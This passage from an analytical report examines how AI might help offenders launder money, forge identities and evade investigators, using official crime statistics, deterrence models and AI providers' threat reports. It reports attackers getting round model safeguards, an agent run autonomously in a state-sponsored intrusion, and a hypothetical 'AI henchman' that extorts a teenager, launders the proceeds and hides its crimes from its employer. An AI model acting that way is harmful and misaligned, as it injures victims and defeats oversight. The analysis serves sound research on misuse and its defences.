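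American banks have also reported such cases. FinCEN (2024) issued an alert that November about deepfakes aimed at financial institutions. From banks' reports, it found that criminals had opened accounts with false identities suspected of being AI-generated, and had used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds. The Treasury's risk assessment repeats this finding but doesn't estimate how many accounts were involved. A bank that spots a false passport may be unable to tell whether its maker used AI, and the best forgeries won't appear in the reports because banks don't detect them.

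Europol, the EU's police agency, told the task force that AI helps both unskilled offenders and professionals who run fraud and laundering for organised crime. Unskilled offenders can now use ready-made tools to impersonate people and get past security checks. The professionals use AI for more sophisticated impersonation, such as copying a victim's browser behaviour and login details to take over their account. In these examples, offenders use AI mostly to get a false identity or access to a real one, and hardly at all for advice on laundering.

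Much of the official evidence about AI and financial crime concerns deceiving victims, which misuse tests already cover. In the task force's best-known example, fraudsters imitated senior executives on a video call and got a finance chief to transfer $25 million. The FBI's complaint centre received more than 9,000 complaints involving AI in the first seven months of 2025, about 2% of the complaints of all kinds it would receive in seven months at its 2024 rate. But victims often can't tell whether AI was involved, and they are even less likely to know how the fraudsters moved the money afterwards.

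The task force's scenarios go much further. They include AI agents that produce invoices for imaginary services, spread payments over many accounts, or recruit and manage hundreds of mules, and an AI adviser that searches for countries with weak controls. The task force says several scenarios draw on real cases but doesn't identify which, so they are better evidence of officials' fears than of actual laundering practice.

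After the Binance theft, the money passed through 11 ledgers in less than four days, in more than 40,000 transactions, at up to 1,300 an hour on the busiest ledger. Observers suspected AI agents, but Elliptic found regular intervals, preset amounts and repeated attempts at failed operations, which are signs of conventional software. Its researcher Tom Robinson wrote that "nothing we have seen demonstrates an AI agent making decisions". An AI may still have written the software, since a program leaves the same pattern on the ledger whoever wrote it. But the case shows that thieves could launder money this fast without an agent in charge, and that speed alone did not get them cash.

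### AI at banks and tracing firms

Banks use AI to check both documents and behaviour. In a case from the task force's paper, a bank noticed that a company's payments had unusual amounts, volumes and timings, and asked the company for photographs of its premises. Using its anti-forgery system, the bank found that the background of the photographs closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer, and concluded that the business was probably fictitious.

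The payments raised the first suspicion, and the photographs then added to it. Forgers who reuse a successful fake can expose the link between their accounts. AI could help them avoid this by making every image different, but the payments would still look odd even if the images were perfect. Financial intelligence units, the national agencies that collect banks' reports, therefore advise banks to watch how money moves through an account after it opens.

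The largest official figure for AI's benefits comes from the Treasury, which recovered over $1 billion in the 2024 financial year with a faster, AI-assisted process for dealing with cheque fraud. The Treasury was recovering suspicious payments, so the figure is weak evidence of how well AI can find a professional launderer. It also covers the whole process, and AI's share is unknown.

Tracing firms now sell AI too. The product list beside Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) includes AI agents for investigating cryptocurrency and an AI tool for assessing cases quickly. The list shows that there is a market for these products, but not how many offenders they have helped to identify. Congress has also taken an interest. In March, the US Treasury (2026) reported to it after a public consultation on tools for detecting crime that involves digital assets, and the law behind the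 consultation specifically mentioned AI.

The task force points out that AI output can lose its value as evidence if nobody can explain how the system reached its conclusion. This is a problem for investigators but not for launderers. A bank can close an account because of an unexplained warning, but a prosecutor needs evidence to show the court. AI may therefore help more with stopping payments than with convicting the people who sent them.

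### Knowledge, accounts and people

A chatbot could help offenders a lot if laundering is hard because they don't know how to do it, but much less if it is hard because they lack the accounts and people to do it with.

The Treasury's account of the professional market points mostly to the second. Brokers set their fees by how hard the money is to collect, launder and deliver, and how hard the cash will be to dispose of. Chinese networks became dominant partly because they also sell dollars to Chinese nationals who want more foreign currency than their government allows. These buyers pay high fees, so the networks can charge criminals less than other launderers do. A competitor with excellent advice from an AI would still have to find those buyers and people to collect the cash.

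According to the Treasury, mules for these networks can operate dozens of accounts at several banks under different false identities, and may make no active effort to keep the accounts open or stay out of banks' reports. They can be careless because they have other accounts to use. One oil-storage investment fraud allegedly involved at least 81 accounts at financial institutions and at least 19 others for buying cryptocurrency.

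This is why forged identities matter more than advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a gang wants to move $1 million, each account can pass on $20,000 before the bank closes it, and one in ten applications with a forged identity succeeds. The gang needs 50 accounts, which takes 500 applications. If AI doubles the success rate, the gang needs only 250 applications. But if the bank's own AI then closes accounts after $10,000, the gang needs 100 accounts and is back to 500 applications. A test that only asked a model to explain laundering would not measure the success rate of applications or the amount each account can move.

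An account in a false name also leaves investigators no mule to arrest and question, so it could raise an offender's chance of escape even if it moved no more money than a mule's account.

AI might also increase the supply of mules. Criminals find them through social media, messaging apps and job forums, and many believe they are helping a romantic partner or doing ordinary work. Persuading such people takes the same skill as defrauding them, so existing tests of how well a model writes scam messages may also partly measure how well it could help with laundering. But the recruits would still be real people, often with accounts in their own names, and the police would have more of them to find in a larger network.

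The cases of the most capable thieves are consistent with a shortage of laundering channels more than of knowledge. TraderTraitor knows how to steal billions and still pays others to launder the proceeds. Lichtenstein knew several ways to launder money, but most of his coins never left the wallet. Laundering advice would probably be most useful to a beginner who has stolen $20,000, knows no launderers and would otherwise deposit the money in their own account. They would still need an account in someone else's name, and unless they could forge an identity good enough to open one, they would have to involve someone who could later identify them.

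## How much deterrence there is to lose

AI help with avoiding capture can weaken deterrence only if people now have some reason to fear capture. England and Wales are a good place to check because officials there publish figures for nearly every stage of a case, from the victim's experience to the sentence.

### Two British claims and their sources

Sleeba C and Nath (2026), in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, review AI tools for police officers who are first to arrive at a cybercrime. To show how often investigations fail, they repeat claims that, in England and Wales, police close about 87% of reported cybercrime cases immediately, without investigating, and that fraud accounts for over 40% of crime but receives less than 1% of police resources.

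The 87% comes from *The UK Justice System is Failing Cybercrime Victims* (2024), a summary by The Cyber Helpline, a charity for victims. The summary doesn't explain how the figure was calculated, but official statistics allow a rough check. According to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*, police forces received 52,949 offences in the year to March 2025 from the national bureau that screens reports. That is 4% of the 1,281,354 frauds and computer misuse offences recorded, which would leave 96% without a police investigation. But two industry bodies supplied about three quarters of the recorded frauds. If only the 354,622 offences that came in through the public reporting service are counted, the share falls to about 85%. The charity's figure is therefore plausible, but it depends heavily on which reports are counted.

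Suella Braverman, then Home Secretary, made the other claim in her foreword to the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy* (2023). She gave no calculation for the 1%, and Which?'s *Why are fraudsters getting away with it?* cites Parliament's Justice Committee for a figure of 2% of police funding. The Cyber Helpline mistakenly repeated her sentence as a claim about cybercrime, even though more than half of frauds do not take place online.

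The 40% is fraud's share of the offences in a household survey. The survey leaves out crimes against businesses, and its headline total excludes sexual offences, stalking and harassment. On this measure, fraud's share has since grown to 46%, or 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, according to estimates from ONS, the national statistics office.

*Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026) reports a law firm's finding that recorded fraud and computer misuse rose by 88% over five years, while police staffing in cyber and economic crime roles rose by 31%. The number of recorded offences per member of staff therefore rose by about 44%. However, some of the increase in offences may come from better recording, and ONS warns against using these records to judge trends.

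### From victim to sentence

The latest outcomes for fraud and computer misuse cover the year to March 2025. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) omits these offences because the police were moving to a new reporting system. In the table, the estimates of incidents come from ONS and the other figures from the Home Office. Computer misuse covers hacking, malicious software and attacks that disrupt online services.

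| Year to March 2025 | Fraud | Computer misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated incidents against individuals | 4.2 million | 692,000 |
| Offences recorded | 1,225,778 | 55,576 |
| Offences referred to a police force | 50,715 | 2,202 |
| Offences closed with a charge or summons | 5,530 | 61 |

Charges equalled about 0.45% of recorded frauds and 0.11% of recorded computer misuse. Based on the survey's estimates, there was one charge for every 760 frauds and one for about every 11,000 computer misuse incidents. For other crimes with a victim, such as theft and assault, the charge rate was 6.3% that year and 7.3% the next. The comparison is rough because some of the charges were for offences from earlier years.

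Many victims never report the crime to the police. The Police Foundation, a think tank, says victims report less than a third of frauds to the police, and the Cyber Helpline says they report 36% of cybercrimes. These figures may be too high. In the year to June 2026, the new reporting service received 348,944 fraud reports directly, equal to about 8% of the frauds in the survey.

The bureau then passes on only cases with a viable lead, and many have none because the offenders are anonymous or abroad. Fraud referrals doubled in the year to March 2025, but 89% of the additional cases, including a very large one, went to London's Metropolitan Police. Outcomes were also rare before AI chatbots existed. The Home Office's *The scale and drivers of attrition in reported fraud and cyber crime* found that only about 2% of cases reported in mid-2013 had any outcome.

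These counts probably understate the risk that people face when they attack large targets. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that organisations often report severe cyber incidents to the National Cyber Security Centre without telling the police reporting service. The official figures also omit frauds that the Serious Fraud Office investigates.

Fraud and hacking investigations tend to fail for different reasons. Of the 42,847 fraud cases that police closed in the year to March 2025, 43% had a suspect but lacked enough evidence or the victim's support, and 34% never had a suspect identified. For computer misuse, those shares were 20% and 76%. Help with staying anonymous would therefore threaten more of the hacking investigations that now succeed, while fraudsters may gain more from help with leaving less usable evidence.

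Few fraudsters reach court, but most of those who do are convicted. According to the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026), an average of 82% of fraud prosecutions over the past five years ended in conviction. The number of prosecutions has fallen by 56% since 2015, and a fraud case takes over 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 for the average case. Courts sentenced 3,631 people for fraud in the year to September 2025, or about one for every 1,100 frauds against individuals.

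That is a very low risk for each fraud, but many fraudsters commit hundreds. Suppose someone commits 50 frauds a year for five years, and each carries a 0.1% chance of eventually being sentenced in court. Their chance of being sentenced for at least one of them is about 22%. If AI halved the risk for each fraud, this would fall to about 12%. A professional might reasonably care about that difference, even though the official rate makes the risk look negligible.

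### Becker's model with numbers

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) that people commit a crime when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. In a simple version of the model, the expected return on an attempt is

*sG* − *pF*,

where *s* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain, *p* is the chance of punishment, and *F* is what the punishment would cost the offender, including lost income and reputation. (The letter *p* stood for success in the earlier formulas.)

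For example, take invented values of *s* = 0.2, *G* = £100,000 and *F* = £500,000. If the chance of punishment is 1%, the expected return is £20,000 minus £5,000, or £15,000. The table shows what happens when AI either doubles the chance of success or halves the chance of punishment.

| Chance of punishment without AI | Return without AI | If success doubles | If punishment halves |
|---|---|---|---|
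| 1% | £15,000 | £35,000 | £17,500 |
| 4% | £0 | £20,000 | £10,000 |
| 20% | −£80,000 | −£60,000 | −£30,000 |

When the risk of punishment is 1%, help with the attack is worth £20,000 to the offender and help with evasion is worth £2,500. When the risk is 20%, help with the attack is still worth £20,000, but help with evasion is worth £50,000. Neither is enough on its own to make the crime profitable at that risk. Doubling the chance of success a second time would still leave a return of −£20,000, but cutting the risk of punishment to below 4% would make the return positive.

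For people who already offend, the result holds whatever values the variables take. If a crime is worth committing, *sG* is larger than *pF*, so doubling the chance of success adds more (*sG*) than removing the risk of punishment does (*pF*). On this model, an active offender would rather have an AI that doubled their chance of success than one that made them impossible to catch. Evasion uplift matters most where the risk of capture is high, which is mostly among people whom that risk now deters.

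Official charge rates are a poor measure of the risk facing people who have been deterred. The rates average over crimes that people chose to commit, so they leave out the accountant who could steal from a client but doesn't because he expects the firm to trace the theft within a week. His risk might be 50% while the national average is below 1%. Even though few offenders are punished, the threat of punishment could still deter many employees, people who would have to use their own bank accounts, and others whom investigators could easily find.

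### Certainty and severity

In Becker's formula, halving the chance of punishment has the same effect as halving its severity, but research on actual offenders suggests that the two are not equivalent. Criminologist Daniel Nagin's review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does, and long prison terms added little deterrence. The evidence for certainty concerned the risk of being caught rather than the risk of being sentenced afterwards.

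This makes evasion more important than the formula implies. If people respond mainly to the risk of capture, governments cannot easily make up for a drop in that risk by lengthening sentences.

Much of the best evidence that policing deters crime comes from studies of extra street patrols. Visible officers discourage people before they commit a crime, and Nagin found little evidence that better detective work afterwards has the same effect. The closest online equivalent to a visible patrol may be a security team that could remove an intruder. Help with staying anonymous after a theft mostly hinders detective work, for which the evidence of deterrence is weakest. We therefore can't assume that the results for street patrols apply in full to a fraudster who might hear from the police two years later.

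### Real risk and perceived risk

People can respond only to the risk they believe they face. Bada, Hutchings and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention*, studied people British police had contacted about low-level cybercrime. Officers had sent them warning letters, visited them, or invited them to day-long workshops on the law and careers in computing. Most recipients of such warnings were young men, often teenagers. In early 2020 the researchers wrote to 182 people asking them to take a survey, and 23 completed it.

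Their reported offending fell sharply after the police contact. Of the 20 who answered questions about this, 14 said they had done none of the listed activities since, and nobody reported doing more than before. But people who thought the police were likely to detect such activities did not report less offending than the others, and neither did people who expected severe consequences. Bada and colleagues concluded that neither belief seemed to have deterred this group.

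The data are too weak to support that conclusion. Only 19 people gave usable answers about detection, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. Most had also stopped offending completely, so there was little variation to explain. If the police had frightened all of them equally, the researchers would have found no correlation even though fear had worked. When asked directly, 12 of the 23 said the contact made them feel more likely to be caught if they offended again, and two said less likely.

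The fall in offending is also weak evidence that the warnings worked, because the study had no comparison group of people the police hadn't contacted. The police typically made contact three to four years after the activity, and some participants had lost interest by then, including one who wrote that he "grew up". Bada and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend a randomised trial.

Becker's model fits this group poorly if the gain means money. Thirteen participants said they had done it for fun, 12 for the challenge and only two to make money. A professional fraudster might react differently to a letter from the police.

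Of the 21 people who answered the survey, 11 thought the police were "very likely" to detect someone using stolen credit cards. The low charge rate for fraud suggests that those 11 overestimated the risk, although police can detect an offender without charging them. Other studies that Bada and colleagues cite found that online offenders and young people usually think the risk is low. The survey respondents may have thought it was higher because the police had visited them at home.

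AI could therefore weaken deterrence without helping anyone hide. A chatbot that accurately reported the charge rate for computer misuse might embolden a nervous teenager. Bad advice could too, if the user trusted it. One participant in the survey thought the police had caught him only because "my method was very amateur", and someone with that belief might try again with a method an AI had recommended. This could lead to more offences and more arrests. A human uplift study of evasion should therefore measure how safe participants feel, as well as whether investigators can find them.

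### What takedowns do

Police have also closed *booters*, websites that flood a target with traffic on a customer's behalf until it stops working. Booters are cheap to use, and many customers are young. These police operations can reduce crime by frightening customers (deterrence), removing a service they need (disruption), or imprisoning the operators so they can't offend. The number of attacks may change in the same way in each case, but AI help with evasion would not undermine all three effects equally.

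Ben Collier and colleagues at Cambridge tried to separate some of these effects in *Booting the Booters* (2019), using five years of attack data. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks fell significantly but briefly after single booters closed. When HackForums, a large hacking forum, shut down its booter market, attacks fell for 13 weeks worldwide. An FBI operation in December 2018 combined arrests with the closure of many sites and cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

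The HackForums result looks like disruption, since the forum closed its market without sending anyone to prison. Court cases, which should work mainly by frightening people, achieved the least. An advertising campaign by Britain's National Crime Agency is better evidence for deterrence. It warned people who searched for booters that using one was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. The adverts took no booters offline, so they presumably worked by changing what potential customers believed about the law or the risk.

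A larger international operation began in December 2022. Vu and colleagues found in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) that over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, although they lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most. The second wave hardly changed the number of attacks.

If takedowns work mostly through disruption, help with anonymity would do little to undo their effect, because even a perfectly hidden customer has nowhere to buy an attack once the site is gone. An AI that could run the attack itself would be a bigger problem, since the customer would no longer need the site, but that help counts as attack uplift rather than evasion uplift. Operators could gain more than customers from evasion help, but they have to advertise, take payments and answer complaints, which limits how well they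 can hide.

Imprisonment depends much more directly on identifying people than deterrence does, so help with evasion would weaken it even if nobody new took up fraud. Britain sentences few people for fraud, which limits this effect too, but each person sentenced may account for many victims.

### Offenders protected by a state

The attack-first argument holds for hackers whom a government employs or shelters, since they have little punishment to fear, but other criminals abroad can still face punishment. Over two thirds of British fraud cases have an international element, according to the Home Office, and many foreign governments do arrest fraudsters. In an operation called Serengeti 2.0, investigators from Britain and 18 African countries arrested more than 1,200 people and recovered $97.4 million. The Home Office also reports that criminals who run scam compounds in Southeast Asia move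 them to other countries to avoid crackdowns. This suggests that they see a real risk of being caught.

A fraudster in a country that sometimes cooperates with foreign investigators could gain a lot from staying unidentified, perhaps more than you would expect from the average British charge rate. Even a state's protection can end if the government changes its policy or the offender travels.

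## What offenders ask AI for, and the records it leaves

AI help with evading investigation can weaken deterrence only if offenders ask for it. AI companies have the best evidence on whether they do, because they can read what their users ask. But asking may also be risky for offenders, since records of their requests could give them away.

### Requests from 832 banned accounts

The most detailed figures come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. It wrote a summary of what each account had done and matched the activities to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations. The table shows how many accounts used Claude, Anthropic's AI, for some of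 these activities.

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defence evasion of any kind | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | about 55% |
| Running malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement (moving through a breached network) | 6.5% |

These attackers apparently wanted help with hiding even more often than with writing malware. The comparison is a little unfair, because defence evasion covers dozens of techniques and malware development is only one. The median account used Claude for 16 different techniques, so it had many chances to include some form of evasion. Still, the figures are strong evidence that offenders have some interest in hiding.

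They mostly wanted to hide software. The three evasion techniques in the table all keep a network's defenders from noticing or stopping an attack, so help with them is largely attack uplift. MITRE's category also covered deleting logs, as Lichtenstein did at Bitfinex, but Guru and colleagues don't list that among the most common techniques.

Some requests came closer to hiding a person. Users wanted help defeating a method that websites use to recognise a returning browser and managing many accounts automatically. Guru and colleagues mention these requests under tool development, not evasion, and don't count them separately.

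The study could not have produced a figure for laundering, however often users asked about it, because ATT&CK has no tactic for it. Users may have asked for other things outside ATT&CK too, even though all 13,873 observations fitted it. Anthropic chose accounts whose activities it could map to ATT&CK, and then looked in them for ATT&CK techniques. It also chose only accounts whose users had broken its rules on cyber activity, so a fraudster who never tried to hack anything would probably not be included.

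In a summary of the study, Anthropic reported that attackers' use of AI had shifted over the year from getting into networks towards what they do once inside. Help with finding valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and help with phishing fell by 8.6%. In the full report, Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle" and say that the most common techniques hardly changed. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose much more, from 33% to 56%, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the increase.

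The later stages in this study, such as copying data out of a network, are still part of the attack. If offenders were also asking for more help after the crime, the study would have missed it.

### Scams and false identities

OpenAI's threat reports describe individual cases and don't give rates, but they cover fraud as well as hacking. One of them, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging than traditional scams and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. Better English helps deceive the victim and also removes a clue to where the writer comes from.

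Some cases involve people lying about who they are. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes schemes to get jobs by deception. In the October edition, OpenAI described an organised crime network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its scams more efficient and error-free, and presented this as an example of offenders fitting AI into their existing work. Financial officials have seen something similar in money laundering, where offenders used AI more to get through identity checks than for advice.

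Google's reports describe attacks that rely increasingly on automation. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI was making attackers more productive at reconnaissance, malware development and social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access or information. By November, the group was describing attackers who deploy several AI agents that work together autonomously. A year earlier, it had found attackers using malware that changes its behaviour while it runs. This may make the malware harder for security software to recognise, but it does not hide who sent it.

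### Accounts that nobody noticed

A company can report only on accounts it noticed, and its filters affect which ones it notices. The Frontier Model Forum describes filters that look for words like "undetectable", which would catch people who want hidden malware more often than other attackers. Anthropic's 84.4% could therefore be too high for attackers in general. Filters are more likely to miss requests for advice on staying anonymous, because these look like questions from a journalist or a victim of stalking. A reader of the company's report might conclude that hardly anyone asks about anonymity, much as court files make offenders look more careless than they are.

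Provider data also doesn't measure uplift. Guru and colleagues don't estimate what the 832 users could have done without Claude, and their figures don't show whether its help kept anyone from getting caught.

An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. According to National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Google has found growing demand for stolen AI accounts, with prices that more than doubled in 2026. A stolen account has the victim's registration details. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes criminal services that resell access to mainstream models. The AI company may then know only the reseller.

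Offenders may also use several companies' models for one operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator did this. Each company would then see a different part of the work, which might not look criminal by itself.

The data do include some sophisticated attackers. The most alarming case in Anthropic's study was a state-sponsored spying operation, which the company disrupted in November 2025 and gave the maximum risk score of 100. Its operators had Claude carry out much of the intrusion autonomously, even though Anthropic could see what it was doing. They may have thought a better model was worth the exposure, particularly if their government would protect them from arrest.

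### What criminals tell one another

Forum posts show what offenders tell each other about AI. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed 163 conversations from 21 cybercrime forums, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors. The conversations date from January to July 2025, well before the current models.

The most common theme was the criminal use of ordinary commercial AI, including ways around its safeguards. Fears about operational security made up only 3.2% of the total. The study's theme percentages are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests a total of 250 coded occurrences. If so, these fears came up eight times.

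The people who raised these concerns were experienced users, and they agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic were actively cooperating with the police. One advised others to imagine they were sitting in an investigator's office whenever they opened a new chat. They also suspected that AI services made for criminals might be traps or might steal from their customers.

Some contributors therefore preferred open-weight models they could run on their own computers, but others said these were far too weak for serious work. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 conversations about legal AI products, compared with 17 for DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight. Many offenders evidently found ChatGPT useful enough to discuss despite its reputation for working with the police.

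Dupont and colleagues list five new uses of AI that forum members discussed. Two were for avoiding detection, by getting past spam filters and defeating tools that recognise a user's browser. The others were rehearsing deceptive conversations, running scam call centres, and negotiating with extortion victims. None was about laundering money or what to do if the police came.

The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, which covers a much larger collection of forum posts, also reports that AI worked well for hiding from automated defences. The most successful uses were disguising patterns that defenders often detect and running social media bots for fraud and misogynistic harassment. Most offenders lacked the skills or resources to do anything very innovative with AI.

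Demand may have grown since then. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, counted 38 posts about AI in criminal markets in December and 1,486 in February, though automated advertising could account for some of the increase. The seller of one product claimed that it got past identity checks at banks and other companies 92% of the time. The product suggests that criminals will pay for help with false identities, which could hinder attribution as well as enable fraud.

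Evidence from forums is also limited. Dupont and colleagues point out that an unknown number of contributors are security analysts pretending to be criminals, and that real offenders may keep valuable knowledge to themselves. An offender who has found a good way to use AI against investigators has little reason to explain it on a forum that investigators read.

### Chat records in court

Chat records have begun to appear as evidence in American courts. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found at least 12 criminal and civil cases in two years. That is a small number, though a newspaper is likely to miss cases in which nobody publicised the chats.

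A student in Missouri who had damaged 17 vehicles asked ChatGPT for advice afterwards. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) reports that the chatbot told him to stay quiet and avoid leaving evidence, according to a transcript the police released. He pleaded guilty and received probation. This was vandalism, not cybercrime, but it shows that asking AI for help with evasion can leave a record that the police later obtain.

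Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports on an Australian case in which a man is accused of downloading almost 9,000 sensitive documents from a court website. Prosecutors allege that he used ChatGPT to write the software and later sought "coaching" on what to say to the police. He has pleaded not guilty.

Police had charged him in April 2025, after seizing two laptops from a home in Sydney. His lawyer told the court in September that there might be no dispute that he was responsible for some of the alleged conduct, but that prosecutors had to prove he knew he lacked permission. The chats may therefore matter more as evidence of what he knew than of who did it. According to his lawyer, he had asked ChatGPT whether "what was done was unauthorised" or a crime. The two sides could disagree over whether this question was a sign of guilt or of honest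 uncertainty.

People may tell a chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a lawyer. But chats don't have the legal protection that conversations with a lawyer have, as TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) points out. Information Age mentions a man in New York who tried and failed to stop the authorities from using records of his conversations with Claude against him.

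In the public cases so far, chat records have helped to convict people more than to identify them. These records may turn out to be like the email and hosting accounts in Tippe and Tippe's American cases, which police often searched but which seldom provided the first lead.

AI companies could supply first leads if they reported suspicious users to the police. Anthropic shares technical indicators and findings with partners in government and industry. But Guru and colleagues don't report how many of the people behind the 832 accounts have been identified or arrested. Someone whose account is banned can try again. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that had come back after earlier misuse.

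Fear of exposure might influence offenders more than exposure itself. Dupont and colleagues suggest that the authorities could spread stories on forums about criminals exposed through the malicious AI tools they used. These stories could put some people off using AI for crime, but they might also persuade the more careful ones to switch to open-weight models. Investigators would then lose the records that made the stories believable.

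### Files on the attacker's own computers

Investigators can sometimes find out how an attacker used AI without the AI company's help. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay about the sources of evidence on AI in hacking, gives two examples. Gambit Security gained access to an attacker's private servers and recovered the standing instructions, permissions file and project folder for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Check Point Research monitored the systems that an attacker was using to develop a malicious program called VoidLink, and found internal documents and code that let it reconstruct how and when the attacker had used AI.

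These finds suggest that AI agents may create evidence that a chatbot does not. An agent needs written instructions and somewhere to keep its work, and a record of a long project could reveal much more than a few questions to a chatbot would. An attacker who runs an open-weight model may leave the same kinds of files, because these files are stored on the attacker's own systems.

Investigators still have to find those systems. They may then learn from the files in great detail how an attack worked, but not the attacker's name, unless the attacker put identifying details in the files or investigators can trace who paid for the server.

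### How long this visibility will last

The essay predicts that outsiders will see less and less of how sophisticated attackers use AI. It describes AI companies' logs as the clearest source of evidence, but expects attackers to abandon hosted services if open-weight models offer similar value for money, if safeguards on closed models become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models.

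AISI found that open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter lag still holds, the open-weight models available in December 2026 match the leading closed models of May to August. AISI warned against assuming that it would hold, because closed models had made unusually large jumps in April and open-weight models might not match those jumps as quickly.

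Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. A long run on one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of the open-weight models. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times got it to comply.

Someone who wants an AI to carry out a whole intrusion gives up several months of progress by choosing an open-weight model, but someone who only wants to know what investigators look for probably gives up very little, because answering that question doesn't require the skills AISI measures. Requests for advice on evasion could therefore disappear from companies' records sooner than requests for help with attacks, and some may never have appeared there.

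Stricter safeguards could speed this up. The essay cites Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with very restrictive limits on cyber tasks. A refusal may stop an attacker, or it may send them to a model that nobody monitors. Unless a company knows how many attackers stop and how many switch models, it can't tell whether a fall in malicious requests means less crime or only that it sees less of it.

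Many offenders will probably stay on commercial services out of convenience, as the forum members seem to have done. Running a powerful open-weight model takes expensive hardware or a rented server, and the server company keeps billing records too. If mostly careless offenders stay, prosecutors could keep using chat records to help convict them, but those records could become a worse guide to what careful offenders want from AI.

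The essay proposes replacing some of the lost information with *honeypots*, decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do. A honeypot would work whether the attacker used a closed or an open-weight model, and it should record plenty while AI agents remain as careless as they are in tests. But it would record only what an agent does inside the decoy, not whether the person running the agent had also asked for help with a false identity or with moving the money.

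## Which kinds of AI help would most weaken investigation

Some kinds of AI help would hurt investigators much more than others. They can be compared by how often the trace they affect has decided cases, whether anyone has seen offenders get AI help with that trace, and whether any published test covers it. The last column of the table is a judgement, not a measurement, and considers only the effect on identifying a person.

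| Kind of help | Has the trace decided cases? | Have offenders used AI for it? | Does a test cover it? | Likely damage to investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts with false identities | Company records helped in many cases but seldom gave the first lead | Yes, according to banks' reports | No | Large for fraud and theft (moderate confidence) |
| Keeping online identities apart | Often: 23 of 123 first leads in the American dark-web cases | Some have asked for it | Only a few StealthBench criteria | Large for newcomers, small for people with a long online history (low confidence) |
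| Replacing human partners | Sometimes: 14 of the 123 first leads came from arrested partners | AI has done work that partners used to do, but no known case shows police losing a witness | Only as help with the attack | Moderate, and could grow (low confidence) |
| Disguising writing style | Rarely, as far as public cases show | Yes, mostly to deceive victims | Authorship experiments, but no misuse test | Small (low confidence) |
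| Blurring technique profiles | Often for groups, rarely for named people | No confirmed case | One experiment, without analysts | Small (moderate confidence) |
| Deleting traces from a victim's network | Unclear | Yes, but nobody has counted separately | Some refusal tests | Small where other companies hold records (low confidence) |
| Getting past security software | Rarely, once a crime is known | Very often | Yes, several | Small (moderate confidence) |

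The top three rows could easily belong in a different order, because most of the cases counted had little to do with hacking or fraud. Investigators also seldom relied on one kind of evidence, so losing one trace would often slow a case without ending it. The bottom row's position is more certain, because getting past security software does little to hide the offender's identity once police investigate.

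### AI in place of accomplices

A criminal who works with other people has to trust them not to talk. In the law review article *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could remove some of this risk. They call agents "AI henchmen" if they are loyal to whoever instructs them and will break the law when it serves that person's interests. Such an agent has no selfish reason to betray its employer for a plea bargain. Its memory could be erasable, which would leave the police less evidence, and it would lack the impulsiveness that often gets criminals into trouble. It might even hide its crimes from its employer, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them.

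This is an argument about what agents could do, illustrated with invented stories. In one, set in 2028, a gang tells an agent to find and extort members of an online chat group who have recently made money from cryptocurrency. The agent works out the identity of a 16-year-old boy, threatens him, and gets $90,000. It sends the coins to the gang through a service that mixes different people's money. Nobody outside the gang takes part, so no hired helper could inform on it. The story ends when the coins reach the gang, so it doesn't cover how the gang would spend them.

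The American cases suggest a limit on how much police would lose if AI replaced human partners. Most of the first leads from arrested partners were in cases against drug sellers, and an AI cannot pack drug parcels. Partners also help police after the first lead, since they can testify and their phones and messages can provide evidence.

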